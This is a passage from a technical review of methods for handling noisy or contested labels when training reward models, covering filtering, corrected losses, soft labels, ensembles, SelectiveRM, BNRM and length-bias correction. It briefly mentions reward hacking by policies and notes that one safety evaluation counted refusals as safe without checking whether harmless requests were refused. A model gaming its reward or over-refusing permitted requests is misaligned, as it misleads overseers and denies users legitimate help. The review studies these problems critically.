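| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% (60% kept) |

Unlike many filtering experiments, this one included random subsets as a control. Filtering beat random selection at nearly every dataset size, so a smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the gains. But GPT-4 was also the judge, and the filter had kept the pairs whose labels GPT-4 tended to agree with, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's own preferences.

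The reward models had similar pairwise accuracy with and without filtering. The paper reports that filtering raised their "calibrated accuracy", but this metric measures confidence, as the average probability the models gave to the recorded label. The 60/40 example shows how filtering can raise confidence while making calibration worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues also saw performance drop when they kept too little of the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning a simplified preference.

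Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. It measures how far the loss on a single label is from the loss averaged over many annotators. With $p$ as the true preference probability and $m$ as the margin, they give the mean squared difference as

$$\text{MSE} = \left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\right] \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

They conclude that data with high and consistent preference probabilities is best. However, the formula multiplies two averages as if $p$ and $m$ were unrelated, although in the Bradley-Terry model $p$ is the logistic function of $m$. For a single pair, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2m^2$, which is zero for an exact tie and largest when $p$ is about 78%, so it gives no reason to remove near-ties first.

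Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, offer a different theoretical argument. They study regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. If $E$ is the squared error of the learned rewards, regret is at most a constant times

$$E^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best response usually wins clearly. With $E = 0.001$ and ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.1 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.03 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.001 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

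A reward model's errors thus cause less regret when preferences are clear. But $\alpha$ describes the prompts on which we measure regret. Removing contested pairs from the training data raises $\alpha$ for the prompts that remain but doesn't change it for the prompts that users send.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues trained small neural networks on 16,384 comparisons between two actions. They redrew the preference probability of each of 10% to 80% of the training pairs from between 0.4 and 0.6, then tested the networks on clean data. Regret rose and became more variable as the share of altered pairs grew. Luo and colleagues take this as support for careful curation and possibly for filtering out ambiguous pairs.

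The ambiguity in the altered pairs was artificial, though. Many of them had a clearly better option, and the experiment gave them near-random labels. Altering 60% of pairs this way reverses about as many clear preferences as flipping 30% of all labels at random. The simulation confirms that corrupted labels do harm, but it provides little evidence about pairs on which people are divided. It also doesn't test whether removing the altered pairs lowers regret.

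### Difficult pairs in DPO

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with larger gaps produced better policies. One possible reason is likelihood displacement, in which DPO on two similar responses lowers the probability of both, including the chosen one. A separate reward model doesn't generate text, so this reason for removing close pairs doesn't apply to it.

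Even for DPO, removing difficult pairs had mixed results. Pang and colleagues tested SelectiveDPO, which discards the pairs with the highest validation loss, on a benchmark of open-ended prompts. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the win rate from ordinary DPO's 16.8% to 30.4% but lowered the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 8.9%. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, the length-corrected rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%. Pang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they may not have found the best settings for SelectiveDPO.

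Pang and colleagues got better length-corrected results by keeping the 7,387 closest pairs and training the policy to imitate the chosen response in each. Because this training never uses the rejected responses, the gain shows that the chosen responses were good examples, but not whether the preferences between such similar responses were informative.

### Training on different levels of agreement

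Many annotators judged the same pairs in part of the summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. They split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used these repeated judgements to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, pairs chosen to span a range of agreement levels, and a random sample.

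They trained a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. On 1,267 test pairs, the model trained on a range of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. They then tested the models under prompt shift by comparing their scores for summaries of news articles with expert ratings. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, with their average in the last column.

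| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The reward model trained only on high-agreement pairs was the best at judging factual consistency, but it judged coherence and relevance worse than models trained on either mixed set. Experts and non-experts also disagree most about coherence and relevance. Filtering for agreement may therefore make a reward model better at judging qualities that people can check and worse at judging the ones people find hardest.

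Agreement may not fully explain these differences. Gooding and Mansoor say the random sample had similar agreement levels to the sample chosen to cover a range of agreement, yet the models trained on them differed by 0.34 on factual consistency. Something other than agreement must have caused much of that difference, and it could have affected the high-agreement model too.

Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy and measured the word overlap between its summaries and human-written ones. The reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement again gave the best results. The high-agreement reward model had good accuracy on the test pairs, but using it to train the policy did not improve two of the three overlap measures. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that easy comparisons teach superficial signs of quality. Training on the lowest-agreement pairs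 did worst in every test, so contested pairs seem to help when mixed with other pairs but work poorly alone.

### What majority labels hide

A score difference near zero can mean that nobody has a strong preference, or that people have strong and opposite ones. A wrong ranking matters little in the first case, but in the second it goes against some users' strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. For their study, they restored the high-disagreement pairs that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

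Researchers trained separate reward models from Llama 3 8B, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label. Using only the majority label has the same effect as dropping the labels that disagree with it. One type of reward model, trained to predict the majority's ratings in HelpSteer2, scored the two responses 1.57 apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. The average gap for contested pairs was about halfway between these, at 1.22. For contested pairs with strong opposite preferences, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for pairs with an agreed winner.

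Training on every label made the reward models less confident on both agreed and contested pairs. In Bradley-Terry models trained on MultiPref, the average probability of the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Whichever labels the models were trained on, the difference between the two responses' scores was no better than chance at separating contested pairs from agreed ones. A single score can show that 60% of people prefer an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

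Zhang and colleagues then used all the annotations to train reward models that predict both an average score and how much people's scores vary. On MultiPref, these models ranked a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. Their pairwise accuracy was nearly the same (66.4% and 66.3%). The dissenting labels therefore held information that a model could learn without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model without the contested pairs, so their results don't measure what is lost by removing them.

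### Size and relevance

Filtering also makes the dataset smaller, which hurts accuracy more when the data is less repetitive. Of the four datasets Shen and colleagues tested, SafeRLHF benefited most from doubling the training data, with accuracy rising by 2.4% to 4.7% on average. If a filter discards half of such a dataset, better labels have to raise accuracy by at least that much to make up for the lost data. HH-RLHF was more repetitive, and 10% to 25% of its pairs were enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy.

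Outside the training domain, more data often made no difference to RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. The source of the pairs mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Removing pairs that have little to do with the task can therefore help, even when their labels are correct.

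This supports selecting for relevance, which differs from selecting easy or uncontested pairs. Shen and colleagues also tried keeping only pairs whose responses clearly differed in meaning, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. Compared with a random sample of the same size, this helped their 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to those with 1 billion parameters or more.

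### Can easy comparisons teach hard ones?

Clean labels seem to matter most for hard comparisons, where they are also hardest to obtain. Afsharrad and colleagues found that random label noise lowered RewardBench accuracy most on reasoning and the harder chat pairs. Filtering out hard pairs would be safe if a reward model could learn to judge them from easier ones.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested a similar idea on question answering, without reward models. They trained language models on easy or hard questions, tested them on hard ones and calculated

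$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard test. If a model scores 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy data recovers 80% of the gap. For Llama 2 70B, it usually recovered between 70% and 100%.

They then added label errors, with twice the error rate in hard data as in easy data. For science and mathematics questions, training on high-school questions beat training on college questions once the error rates reached 10% for high-school questions and 20% for college questions. These rates are realistic for preference data. If every disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the 80% and 65% agreement rates in the summarisation project imply error rates of about 11% and 23%.

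The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) offers further support from image recognition for avoiding the hardest data. It reports that training a vision-language model only on hard images raised accuracy by 7.08% on similar images but lowered it by 14.07% on a shifted set. Training on easy images kept performance on shifted sets stable.

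*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) cites work closer to preference data, in which Sun and colleagues used a reward model trained on easy data to supervise training on hard data.

These results don't make a general case for filtering preferences, for two reasons. Hase and colleagues compared equal amounts of easy and hard data, whereas a filter removes the hard pairs without adding easy ones. Their questions also have objective answers. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. That could help a reward model judge a difficult proof, but it can't learn how many people want a detailed answer about necklaces from clear-cut comparisons, however many it is trained on.

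### When a filter helps in deployment

Suppose filtering cuts a reward model's error from 20% to 15% on clear comparisons but raises it from 35% to 45% on difficult or contested ones. If 20% of the comparisons in deployment are difficult or contested, overall error falls from 23% to 21%. If half are, it rises from 27.5% to 30%. In this example, filtering reduces overall error only when difficult or contested comparisons make up less than a third of the total. A test set filtered the same way would show an improvement in both cases because it contains few such comparisons.

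Filtering is therefore most likely to help when most of the removed labels are mistakes, similar pairs remain in the data, and users mostly ask for things people agree on. HH-RLHF meets the first two conditions better than most datasets, which may be why filtering so often helps on it.

Prompts from real users are less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and another eight were underspecified. Filtering for agreement would tend to remove comparisons on prompts like these.

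Filtering out difficult or contested pairs removes the examples near the boundary between requests a model should refuse and requests it should answer. The remaining data may teach a reward model to favour refusing to help with a burglary and answering a question about running. It would contain little about borderline requests, such as one involving a video game in which players overthrow the US government, so the reward model's scores there would depend on how it extrapolates from the obvious cases.

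## Can a different training method replace filtering?

A filter decides once, before training, whether to keep each pair, so any correct label it removes is lost. Other methods keep the pairs and change the loss, the model or the scores. If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, a small change to the loss cancels their average effect exactly, but real preference data usually meets neither condition.

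### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose random errors have flipped a share $e$ of the labels. Write $\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $\ell(-m)$ for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{corrected}}(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

In the beach example, a model that scores summary A two points above B has an ordinary loss of 0.127 if the label is A and 2.127 if it is B. With $e = 0.3$, the corrected losses are −1.373 and 3.627. If the labeller preferred A, the dataset records A 70% of the time and B 30%. The average corrected loss is therefore $0.7 \times (-1.373) + 0.3 \times 3.627 = 0.127$, the same as the ordinary loss on the true label.

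This works for any margin, because the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel:

$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)\ell(-m) - e\,\ell(m)}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$$

Label smoothing looks similar but adds the second term instead of subtracting it: $(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the two losses simplify to

$$\ell_{\text{smoothed}}(m) = \ell(m) + e\,m, \qquad \ell_{\text{corrected}}(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

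Smoothing penalises large margins, while the correction rewards them. In the earlier example, flipping 30% of labels shrank the ideal margin from 2.20 to 0.66. The corrected loss restores it to 2.20, but smoothing with $e = 0.3$ shrinks it further, to 0.26. Smoothing can still help in practice because it limits memorisation. With $e = 0.3$, the loss on any single label is lowest at a margin of 0.85, so the model can't reduce its loss by becoming more confident than that about a label that may be wrong.

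The corrected loss is right on average but varies more from label to label, with a standard deviation of $|m|\sqrt{e(1-e)}/(1-2e)$. At a margin of 2, where the true loss is 0.127, the standard deviation is 0.75 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.3 at 30% and 9.9 at 45%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels no longer contain any information about the preference.

The corrected loss also has no lower bound on a single recorded label. With $e = 0.3$, it falls by about 0.75 for every extra point of margin once the margin is large, so a model that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident in every label, including the wrong ones. Training has to stop early or limit the margins in some other way.

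Forward correction avoids this by including the chance of a flipped label in the predicted probability. Its loss is $-\log[(1-e)\sigma(m) + e\,\sigma(-m)]$, which never falls below $-\log(1-e)$. At a margin of −2, the gradient has magnitude 0.12 instead of the usual 0.88, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has much less influence, even if it is a correct label on a difficult pair.

### When errors depend on content

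A single flip rate can be right on average but wrong for every kind of pair. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong in three-fifths of a dataset. In the other two-fifths, the shorter answer is better but annotators favour length, so 60% of labels are wrong. The overall rate is 30%.

This example uses pairs from each group on which 90% of careful labellers would agree. In the first group, the better answer wins 82% of recorded comparisons. Correcting for a 30% flip rate raises this to an impossible 130%, so the margin grows without limit. In the second group, the better answer wins only 42%, and the correction lowers this to 30%. The ideal margin moves from −0.32 to −0.85, which strengthens the reversed preference.

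The correction also treats honest disagreement as error. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the detailed answer about necklaces and the other 40 sincerely disagree, correcting for 30% flips raises the answer's apparent support to 75%. Removing half of the dissenting labels would also raise it to 75%. A method can therefore keep every pair and still lose information about how divided people are.

Choosing $e$ is also difficult, since estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF range from 10% to 39%.

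### Soft labels and adaptive margins

A soft label uses the share of annotators who chose each response. If a share $s$ chose A, and $m$ is A's score minus B's, the loss is

$$s\,\ell(m) + (1-s)\,\ell(-m)$$

The ideal margin is then the one that predicts a probability of $s$. For the necklace answers, that margin is 0.41, which matches the 60/40 split. Training on every annotator's vote as a separate pair has the same effect.

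Soft labels need several votes per pair, and a few votes give only a rough estimate. If two of three annotators choose A, the target is 67%, and if all three do, it is 100%, which no finite reward margin can match. Adding one imaginary vote to each side lowers the 100% target to 80%. Soft labels don't correct for random flips, which still pull the average vote share towards one half, or for a bias common to most annotators.

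Another approach changes the target margin between the two scores. The loss becomes $\ell(m - \delta)$, where the developer sets $\delta$ higher for pairs with a clearer preference. At a margin of 2, the gradient is 0.12 with $\delta = 0$ but 0.5 with $\delta = 2$, so training keeps moving the scores apart. Wang and colleagues proposed using the average margins from their ten reward models to set both $\delta$ and soft labels. A doubtful label then has less influence, but the pair stays in the dataset.

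Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compared several of these methods after flipping 25% of labels. They trained separate reward models from two small Gemma models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on three other benchmarks.

Label smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench in three of the four settings, by up to 7.2 percentage points, but lowered it on MT-Bench in three of the four. Adding a margin to the loss raised accuracy more consistently, in 14 of 16 comparisons with standard training.

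### Averaging several reward models

Reward models trained with different random seeds memorise different errors, so averaging their scores can reduce the effect of each error. Coste and colleagues also penalised responses whose scores varied across their five models. Together with a small KL penalty, this prevented overoptimisation with noisy labels without lowering the policy's final quality.

An ensemble requires training, storing and running several models. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues instead proposed averaging the models' weights into a single reward model. The models all start from the same pretrained model, which usually keeps their weights compatible enough to average.

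A simplified network shows why weight averaging could limit memorised errors. Suppose one weight detects a feature and a second weight adds it to the score. If only one of five models learned the feature, averaging their scores keeps a fifth of its effect. Averaging their weights shrinks both weights to a fifth, so only 1/25 of the effect remains. A feature that all five models learned with the same weights keeps its full effect either way. Weight averaging therefore favours patterns that every model learns, which are more likely to reflect consistent preferences than memorised labels.

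But neither kind of averaging removes a bias that most annotators share, because every model will probably learn it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In Duan and colleagues' tests without added noise, an ordinary ensemble changed RewardBench accuracy by only −1.2 to +2.1 points.

### Leaving examples out during training

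Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM, which chooses examples to ignore while the reward model is training. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The two sets are the recorded labels and the model's current predictions.

Matching the label of example $i$ with the prediction for example $j$ has the cost

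$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a numerical representation of a prompt and response, $r_i$ is the recorded label and $\hat r_j$ the predicted score. A match is cheap if the two texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a set fraction of the data and leaves out the most expensive part. For instance, if a batch contains four similar refusals labelled safe and a fifth labelled unsafe, the fifth label is expensive to match and probably has no influence on that training step. It can return in a later step, unlike a pair removed before training.

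This method therefore filters the data, though not permanently. Its theoretical guarantee covers only the examples it selects. It also assumes that similar texts deserve similar scores, which can fail when two proofs differ only by one incorrect step.

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues converted ratings of single responses into positive and negative labels and flipped 20% of the labels. They trained a small network on frozen representations from an existing reward model. The table compares methods by R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the predictions explain.

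| Method | Leaves examples out? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | No | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Negative label smoothing | No | 0.195 | 0.441 | 0.703 |
| Estimated soft labels (ILDE) | No | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Two networks that select low-loss examples (Co-Teaching) | Yes | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
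| Optimal transport with all examples | No | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| SelectiveRM | Yes | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Negative label smoothing, which subtracts the loss on the opposite label as the corrected loss does, beat forward correction on all three datasets. SelectiveRM did best, but its lead over estimated soft labels was small. Much of its advantage over the version that used every example came from being able to leave some out, so these results don't show that keeping every example is better.

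SelectiveRM's performance declined slowly as the flip rate rose. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.791 with 5% of labels flipped to 0.772 with 20%. Pan and colleagues designed the method for errors that depend on content, but they describe the flips as occurring at fixed rates for positive and negative labels.

The developer must also decide how much data to leave out. Pan and colleagues based this amount on Cleanlab's estimate of the noise. That estimate is implausibly high for HH-RLHF, so using it there could discard many correct labels.

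To test the effect on policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B were trained for 20 steps of reinforcement learning on safety prompts. Compared with a standard reward model, SelectiveRM raised Qwen's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT, two of the three benchmarks used, both consisting of harmful requests. Llama's scores rose by 0.012 and 0.036, respectively. The judge counted refusals as safe, and the evaluation did not check whether the policies also refused harmless requests. All three benchmarks tested the policies on prompts from a different distribution than the training data, but the reward models' R² was measured only on their original datasets.

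### A reward built from non-negative parts

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) of Duan and colleagues changes how the model calculates a score. An ordinary reward model multiplies a long list of internal features by positive or negative weights. BNRM converts those features into 1,024 factors that can be zero or positive, then calculates

$$r(x,y) = \theta(x,y)^\top \Phi$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly each factor is present in a response and $\Phi$ gives each factor a non-negative weight common to all responses.

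Training treats both $\theta$ and $\Phi$ as uncertain and samples their values. The loss includes a penalty for moving far from a prior distribution that favours small values, which pushes the model towards using a few factors. In principle, a factor that matches only a few wrong labels should end up with little weight. The developer doesn't need to estimate a flip rate or remove pairs, but must choose the penalty's strength.

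The table gives the accuracy of models trained from the older Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs. Only the first column uses test pairs from the training source. GRM, another method that keeps all pairs, trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it.

| Method | Labels flipped | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
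| Standard | 25% | 66.0% | 61.5% | 65.8% | 61.1% |
| Label smoothing | 25% | 65.7% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Added margin | 25% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| GRM | 25% | 71.1% | 76.0% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| BNRM | 0% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| BNRM | 25% | 71.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% | 67.6% |

BNRM trained with flipped labels scored higher on every test than standard training with the original labels, but it was already much better without added noise. Flipping labels lowered BNRM's RewardBench accuracy by 4.9 points and standard training's by 3.4, although BNRM lost less on the other tests. With the newer Gemma 2 2B, flipping labels lowered the standard model's RewardBench accuracy by 8.2 points but did not lower BNRM's. Much of BNRM's advantage therefore comes from better general performance, and its resistance to noise depends on the model and the test.

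The hardest comparisons remained a problem. With 25% of labels flipped, BNRM trained from Gemma 2B was 43.2% accurate on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, which is worse than chance and slightly worse than standard training.

Duan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against a larger BNRM, based on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two starting policies on eight benchmarks. But the benchmark scores they list for the starting policies average 67.5 and 62.1, not the reported 62.8 and 55.7, so the actual gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, one on reading comprehension and one on trivia, account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. For the second policy, four of the five alternatives had a higher average than BNRM.

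A comparison on open-ended prompts was more favourable. GPT-4.1 judged the BNRM policy better than the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 50% of cases and worse in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs and preferred the BNRM policy 51% of the time and the original 31%. This suggests that the training improved the answers, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained in the same way against an ordinary reward model.

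### Removing the effect of length from the scores

A length correction is meant to subtract whatever length adds to the score, rather than remove pairs. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount per token, which assumes that every extra token has the same effect.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* drops that assumption. The method first trains an ordinary reward model. A second, much smaller network then learns to predict its scores from response length alone. Finally, the reward model continues training on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the estimate of the length effect stays current.

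In the fitted curves, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token large enough to correct the scores of short responses would therefore be too large for long ones.

The experiments used 30,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF. The table shows the accuracy of separate reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, split by which response was longer. It also shows length-corrected results for selecting the best of eight responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. ODIN is an earlier method that trains separate outputs for length and quality.

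| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer | Best-of-8 win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

Bias fitting lowered the reward model's accuracy by 7 points on pairs where the longer response was chosen and raised it by 9 points where the longer response was rejected, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The corrected model was also better at labelling pairs for DPO. With its labels, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and its average answer shrank from 254 to 174 tokens.

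Causal regularisation has the stricter aim that changing only a response's length should not change its score. Most datasets lack pairs of responses that differ only in length, so one approach penalises differences between the model's internal representations of short and long responses. Another approach, RRM, changes the data. *Bias Fitting* describes it as using a causal model to create additional training pairs with a more even distribution of irrelevant features.

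Like balancing, these methods can remove a justified preference for longer answers. The paper on bias fitting acknowledges that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail.

Reducing the correlation between score and length also doesn't guarantee better judgement. Duan and colleagues tested BNRM on the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation fell from 0.488 with standard training to 0.123, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points from 33.6%, so the model still preferred the worse response in most pairs.

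### Reward models that now penalise length

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some reward models have the opposite problem. They tested four recent models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For school mathematics questions, they compared an incorrect answer first with a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and then with a more verbose version of the same correct answer, averaging 477 words. A model unaffected by verbosity should prefer the correct answer equally often in both tests.

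The DeBERTa model chose the verbose correct answers much more often than the concise ones. Several newer models did the reverse, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length. Three of the four newer models come from Skywork-Reward-V2, the project whose human-guided filtering greatly improved benchmark scores.

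The models differ in more than curation, so the experiment does not isolate curation as the cause. Rewriting an answer to nearly three times its length may also make it harder to follow or introduce mistakes. A penalty on verbose mathematics may not extend to other tasks. On the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.267. Applying the same length correction to all prompts could therefore help with one task and hurt another.

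Fein and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. They subtracted the average internal representation of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct answers, which gave a direction $p$ associated with verbosity. For any new response with representation $h$, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If the model calculates its score as $w^\top h$, the correction changes the score by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. This lowers the scores of verbose responses if the model rewards verbosity and raises them if the model penalises it, so the developer doesn't need to know the direction of the bias beforehand.

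It reduced the gaps on the mathematics questions in both kinds of model. On RewardBench 2, the DeBERTa model's correlation with length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, while the Llama-based Skywork model's rose to 0.305. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant loss of quality, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, about the difference between the top five models on the leaderboard.

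The correction also helped when the models selected from 64 responses. On mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended prompts, the length-corrected win rate rose for four of the five models. For these prompts, the team calculated a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so the method may need examples from each kind of deployment.

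### What each method needs

Keeping the data doesn't remove the need to know something about its errors.

| Method | What the developer needs | What the method can lose or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing flagged pairs | A reliable way to identify wrong labels | Correct labels on difficult or contested pairs |
| Corrected loss | The flip rate for each kind of pair | Honest disagreement, if treated as error |
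| Soft labels | Several votes per pair | Biases that most annotators share |
| Weight averaging | Several training runs from one starting model | Errors that every run learns |
| SelectiveRM | The share of wrong labels and useful text representations | Unusual examples with correct labels |
| BNRM | A suitable penalty strength | Errors consistent enough to earn a large weight |
| Length correction | Evidence that the effect of length is unwanted | Justified preferences for detail or brevity |

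Pan and colleagues compared keeping and leaving out examples most directly, because every method in their experiment used the same noisy data. They did not test a filter based on a committee of outside reward models, the method that did best in PrefCleanBench. Duan and colleagues compared BNRM only with other training methods, and the paper on bias fitting did not test length balancing.

A developer can also combine filtering with a different training method. After a committee of models is used to remove the labels that contradict its predictions, most of the remaining errors are ones the models also make. These errors depend on content, so a loss corrected for one overall flip rate fits them poorly. Soft labels from new annotators are more useful here, because people may disagree with a label that matched every model's prediction.

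## How can a reward model be tested and kept accurate where it is used?

A developer who has filtered the data or changed the loss still has to test whether the reward model ranks responses correctly in deployment. Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide, especially if those pairs passed through the same filter as the training data. Better tests use deliberately altered prompts or responses, or new comparisons of the current policy's responses. The experiments below tested separate reward models unless DPO is named.

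### Changed prompts and changed responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early test that separated the two kinds of shift. They used a small DeBERTa reward model and the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

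| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the posts lowered it by only 2. But a small drop in accuracy when prompts change can be a sign of weakness. Randomly changing words in the posts lowered accuracy less than the team expected, even when the posts had become completely random. If a model can rank summaries without a readable post, its ranking probably depends little on what the post says.

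When a few words in the summaries were randomly changed, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When many words were changed, its confidence also fell sharply, and it was better calibrated than on the original summaries because it was close to guessing and its probabilities reflected that. An optimised policy writes fluent text that differs moderately from the training responses, so the model is probably overconfident on that text too.

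LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the quantity $-\log(e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)})$, which is high when both scores are low. Pairs with translated summaries had a higher value than untranslated pairs about 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For translated posts, the figure was 63%. This check is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because optimisation raises the scores, so the policy's responses would look more familiar the further they moved from the training data.

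### Explicit and implicit reward models

In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared the implicit reward models learned by DPO with explicit reward models, which are trained separately. They trained both kinds on one of three preference datasets and tested them on five others, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of these tests. The implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when only the prompts or only the responses changed.

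The two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, so testing on those pairs would have given no reason to choose one over the other. Before using a DPO policy to label new data, a developer should test it on the new prompts and responses.

### When the best answer depends on the prompt

Most reward model benchmarks compare a good response with a bad one. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, instead tested whether reward models favour the response that fits a particular user's request. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response has its own prompt, written afterwards to suit it. In one set of prompts about the meaning of "armed robbery", one asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward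 model should score the short, formal answer highest for the first prompt and the long, casual one highest for the second.

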